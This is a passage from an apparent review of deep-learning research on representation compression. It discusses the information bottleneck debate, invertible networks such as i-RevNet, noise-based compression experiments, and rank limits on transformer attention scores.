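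Testing this further requires a penalty that changes rank, which may be impossible once a network has collapsed. In *Force without transmission* (2026), a study of deep networks outside reinforcement learning, none of the penalties restored rank in any of ten collapsed networks. By the time it reached the weights, one penalty's gradient was about 0.4% as large as the task's, and another's was about 8%. A better test in reinforcement learning would apply the penalty before collapse, confirm that rank stayed higher, and compare the results with those of a sham penalty that restrains activations and value estimates to the same degree as the real penalty.

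## Architectures that prevent or force compression

A penalty may fail to change the property it targets, but an architecture can guarantee that property. Researchers have built some networks that cannot lose information about their input before the final layers and others that must lose some, then compared their accuracy with that of ordinary networks. Most of this work uses "compression" to mean losing information about the input, not reducing dimension.

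### The information bottleneck

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that deep networks avoid overfitting largely because they discard information about the input. They measured this with mutual information:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the input X, in bits, and H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains once we know a layer's activations T. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, H(X) is 12 bits. If the activations revealed only which of 64 equal groups the input belonged to, H(X|T) would be 6 bits, so the mutual information would be 12 − 6 = 6 bits.

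According to the theory, an ideal layer minimises

I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

where Y is the label and β sets how much predicting the label matters relative to discarding the input. Stretching a representation changes neither term, so this theory avoids the difficulty that a readout can compensate for a change in the spectrum.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small tanh networks, whose layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, on a yes-or-no task with 4,096 possible inputs. To estimate mutual information, they divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. The layers gained information about the label in a short first phase of training, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a few examples.

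### Changing the activation function

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe et al. (2018) repeated the experiment and then replaced tanh with ReLU. The tanh network compressed as before. In the ReLU layers, information about the input rose throughout training, and the ReLU network still generalised well.

They explained the difference with a single neuron that multiplies a random input by a weight. When the weight is small, all the activations lie near zero and share a few bins. A larger weight spreads them over more bins, which raises the measured information. But tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, so a very large weight pushes about half the activations into the top bin and half into the bottom one, leaving about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so the measured information keeps growing with the weight.

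Switching the activation function changes the gradients as well as the compression, so we can't use this comparison to determine whether compression helps a given network. It is still evidence against the claim that networks need a compression phase to generalise, because a single accurate network without one is a counterexample. Saxe and colleagues also found that compression didn't guarantee generalisation, since tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted modestly. Compression didn't depend on randomness in the training updates either, since it also appeared when every update used the whole training set.

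Networks may still need to discard some of their input. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 100 inputs, 70 of which were irrelevant to the task. The network's information about the irrelevant inputs eventually fell, but its total information about the input did not, because it was learning more about the other 30. The network discarded the irrelevant information while fitting the task, not in a separate phase afterwards.

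### What the bins measured

The true mutual information in the original tanh networks doesn't change during training. For almost any setting of the weights, the 4,096 inputs produce 4,096 different activation vectors, however close together some of them are. The exact activations therefore identify the input, so the mutual information is always 12 bits. If the inputs are continuous, it is infinite, because exact activations can specify an input to unlimited precision.

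Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) confirmed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the estimate of mutual information approaches 12 bits throughout training as the bins shrink. They concluded that coarse bins measure clustering rather than mutual information. Activations occupy fewer bins when they gather into a few tight clusters than when they are spread out.

Goldfeld and colleagues added slight random noise to every hidden neuron, in both training and use, so that mutual information could change. The noise makes nearby activations hard to tell apart, so clustering destroys information. On handwritten digits, networks with slight noise made about 50 errors, the same as a network without noise. In a noisy version of the original tanh network, mutual information rose, then fell as activations from the same class clustered.

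Training the network with a penalty that pushes the rows of each weight matrix to be perpendicular and of length 1 kept most neurons away from the flat ends of tanh, and both the tight clusters and the compression disappeared. Test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it. The unpenalised network's test loss began to rise late in training, while two of its layers were still compressing, but the penalised network's test loss did not.

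Like Han and colleagues' experiment on loosened clusters, this result is evidence that tight clustering isn't necessary. It is weak evidence that clustering does harm, because the penalty also limits the size of the weights, which could have kept the test loss from rising. Goldfeld and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength from seven values, and one percentage point is at most 41 of the 4,096 possible inputs.

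ReLU doesn't always prevent compression. Goldfeld and colleagues built a small network with leaky ReLU, which passes on a tenth of any negative input, and the network's activations clustered and lost information.

### How much ordinary networks discard

Large image classifiers lose much of what enters their layers, and training is only one of the reasons. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) used a linear decoder to try to reconstruct each convolutional layer's small input patches from the layer's output, and measured the share of the variance it recovered. Among layers that read more than one position at a time, this share fell from nearly 100% in the first to between 10% and 40% in the last for seven of nine ImageNet networks. In the other two, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, it was still 66% and 79% in the last such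 layer.

The loss depended strongly on how tight a bottleneck each layer was. Spiridonov and colleagues divided the number of directions needed to hold 98% of the patches' variance by the number of output channels. Layers with a ratio below 1 kept almost everything, at any depth. They also compared each trained layer with a random layer of the same shape, and the difference varied between architectures. Giving a random layer the trained weights' singular values tended to lower recovery, while giving it the trained weights' directions tended to raise it.

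These measurements don't test accuracy, and a linear decoder can miss information that a better one would find. But they show why observing that a network discards information isn't enough to attribute this to training, let alone to explain generalisation.

### Networks that can't lose information

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested whether losing information is necessary by building a network whose layers are invertible. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs

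(b, a + F(b))

where F is a stack of ordinary convolutions and ReLUs. F itself doesn't have to be invertible. Suppose a is 3, b is 2 and F squares its input. The output is then (2, 7). To undo the block, we read off b = 2, compute F(b) = 4 again, and subtract it from 7 to recover a = 3. Where an ordinary network shrinks the image by discarding values, i-RevNet moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels.

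Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet. One pads its input with channels of zeros so that later layers can be wider. The other keeps the number of activations constant from the image to the last block.

| Network | Parameters | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet, partly reversible | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, wider version | 181 million | 24.7% |
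| i-RevNet, constant size | 29 million | 26.7% |

In practice, the inverse reconstructed ImageNet images from the output of the constant-size network's last block with a relative error of about three parts in a million.

A network can therefore classify ImageNet well without losing information from layer to layer. This is stronger evidence than the ReLU result because it doesn't depend on an estimate of mutual information. Discarding information may still help a little, because the i-RevNet that matched the ResNet had seven times as many parameters, and the one of similar size had an error rate two percentage points higher. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that more tuning could reduce this gap, and that narrow early layers explain some of it.

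i-RevNet does discard information at the very end. After the last block, it averages each channel over a 7 × 7 grid, which reduces 150,528 activations to 3,072, and then applies a ReLU and the readout. Any classifier has to discard most of its input by the time it outputs one of 1,000 labels. The experiment shows only that this can wait until the last step.

### What invertibility leaves open

An invertible network can still change the geometry of its representations. It can squeeze them along some directions without losing information, which can change their effective dimension and pull a class into a tight cluster.

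Jacobsen and colleagues found signs of this in the constant-size i-RevNet. They trained a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the activations at each depth, using 100 of the ImageNet classes. Both became more accurate with depth, much as they did in a ResNet. When they projected the averaged activations of the last block onto about 200 principal components and then fitted the classifiers, they kept nearly all the accuracy.

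They also measured how the last block responds to small changes in an image. For a typical image, 1,000 of the roughly 150,000 directions of change accounted for 80% of the total squared response, and 10,000 accounted for 97%. The network therefore barely responds to small changes in most directions. With noise of the kind Goldfeld and colleagues added, it would lose much of the information it keeps in principle.

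Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, cite reversible networks as accurate networks with very limited scope for neural collapse. The invertible layers can't collapse exactly, because they can't map two different images to the same point. But they can bring two images arbitrarily close together, and the averaging and ReLU that follow could merge them. The accuracy of i-RevNet, a reversible network, is therefore not good evidence against a role for clustering.

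Another design, from *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018), limits how much each block can shrink distances. A block adds a correction to its input, and the corrections for two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs, where L is less than 1. Two points a distance d apart therefore stay at least (1 − L)d apart after one block. This limit is loose in a deep network. If L is 0.9, one block can shrink a distance tenfold, and ten blocks can shrink it by a factor of ten billion. A test of clustering would need a much tighter limit on the whole network and a check that its classes stayed spread out.

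### Forcing a network to discard information

Adilova and colleagues also trained networks that have to discard information. These networks add noise to one layer, and the training loss is

I(X;Z|Y) + β · cross-entropy

where Z is the noisy representation. The first term is the information Z carries about the input beyond what the label already gives. The network can reduce it by adding more noise, so a small β forces more compression.

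Across four combinations of architecture and image dataset, stronger compression (a smaller β) went with lower accuracy, and the rank correlation between β and test accuracy was 0.88. However, a smaller β also gives less weight to fitting the labels, and training accuracy fell too. The gap between training and test accuracy tended to be slightly smaller in networks that kept less information (rank correlation 0.33). This fits the bottleneck theory's claim that compression limits overfitting, but those networks also tended to have lower test accuracy.

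In a second set of networks, Adilova and colleagues kept the level of noise fixed and used a penalty to tighten or loosen the classes. The penalty reliably changed clustering, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between its strength and the clustering measure. Its strength had a correlation of −0.02 with training accuracy and 0.09 with the generalisation gap. These results are consistent with clustering having little effect on accuracy over this range. However, the analysis could have missed harm to accuracy at both extremes, because a rank correlation can be near zero when accuracy rises and then falls, and the researchers excluded settings that fitted the training data poorly.

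Goldfeld and colleagues found that information fell as clusters tightened during training. But across Adilova and colleagues' roughly 500 trained networks, those that kept more information tended to have tighter clusters, although the relationship reversed under some training settings. A representation can carry little information either because its clusters are tight or because its noise is strong, and strong noise makes clusters looser.

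Adilova and colleagues suggest that generalisation may be a common cause of both properties. The training settings are a more natural candidate, because they come before generalisation as well as the two properties. For example, lowering β adds noise, which removes information, loosens the clusters and makes the labels harder to fit.

### The current debate about information

Recent work has mostly abandoned the claim that every network goes through a compression phase that makes it generalise. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) concludes that the evidence undermines the bottleneck principle as a causal explanation, because networks can generalise without clear compression and can compress but still generalise badly. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) accepts the ReLU counterexample and reformulates the theory around synergy, the information that inputs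 provide only in combination. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), however, argues that feature compression governs generalisation. Its motivating evidence includes the correlation Ansuini and colleagues found between intrinsic dimension and accuracy, which doesn't settle whether intrinsic dimension affects accuracy.

The bottleneck objective is also still used as a training penalty. For example, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies it to a layer of human-readable concepts. Such a penalty could be useful even if ordinary networks don't generalise by compressing.

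Researchers have also studied how much information the weights contain. A compressed representation alone can't guarantee generalisation, because a network could memorise the training labels and represent each image by its label. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that a valid generalisation bound therefore needs a second term for how much the network itself depends on its training data. They prove that this term is at most the number of bits needed to describe the weights.

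Yang and colleagues estimate that number by training a network on successively larger parts of the training set. At each stage, they add up its loss on the next block of labels, which it hasn't seen. They then subtract the final network's loss on all the labels. The result has a correlation of over 0.9 with the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

That correlation is less surprising than it looks, because the measure is nearly a sum of test losses. Each new block serves as a test set for the network trained on earlier blocks, and the final network's loss on its own training data is close to zero. Like Göring and colleagues' nearest-neighbour error, the measure is too similar to test performance to explain it.

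### Limiting the rank of attention scores

An architecture can also force a low rank. In a transformer's attention step, each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the score for a pair of tokens is the dot product of one's query with the other's key. If queries and keys have d numbers each, the matrix of scores has rank at most d. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

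In *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks*, Pasqualetti and Guo (2026) trained small language models with different values of d on children's stories. They also tested a form of attention designed for physical hardware, in which oscillators settle into positions that determine the attention weights. Its similarity matrix has rank at most one more than the oscillators' dimension. The table shows perplexity, averaged over five seeds.

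| Dimension of the queries and keys, or of the oscillators | Softmax attention | Oscillator attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.41 | 10.91 |
| 4 | 9.18 | 10.28 |
| 8 | 8.96 | 9.78 |
| 16 | 8.83 | 9.35 |
| 32 | 8.67 | 9.11 |

Perplexity fell steadily as the allowed rank rose, but training softmax attention with d = 2 instead of 32 raised it by only 0.74. When Pasqualetti and Guo instead cut the rank of attention in a softmax model that was already trained, perplexity rose from 8.67 to 10.6 at rank 33 and to 49.7 at rank 3. They conclude that training under the limit avoids most of this increase, as we would expect if the rest of the network can adapt to the limit.

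The two limits differ, though. The finished model's scores already had rank at most 32, so cutting them to rank 33 would have changed nothing. The cut must have come later, probably in the attention weights, which usually have a much higher rank than the scores. A fairer comparison would cut the finished model's scores before the softmax. Lowering d also removes weights, so some of the harm from training with a small d may come from having fewer parameters.

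Factors other than rank also affected performance. At dimension 2, oscillator attention had a perplexity 1.5 higher than softmax attention, although its rank limit was slightly looser. Making its weights more sharply peaked lowered perplexity from 10.91 to 10.17 without changing the rank limit. Performance also depended on the task. In spoken keyword recognition, two-dimensional oscillators were as accurate as ordinary attention when both had the same kind of information about position.

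This experiment concerns attention scores, not activations. A model with rank-2 scores can still have activations that fill all 128 of its dimensions. To test activations in the same way, an experimenter would train networks with hidden layers of different widths, then compare each with a full-width network whose activations are projected, after training, onto as many directions as the narrower layer has units.
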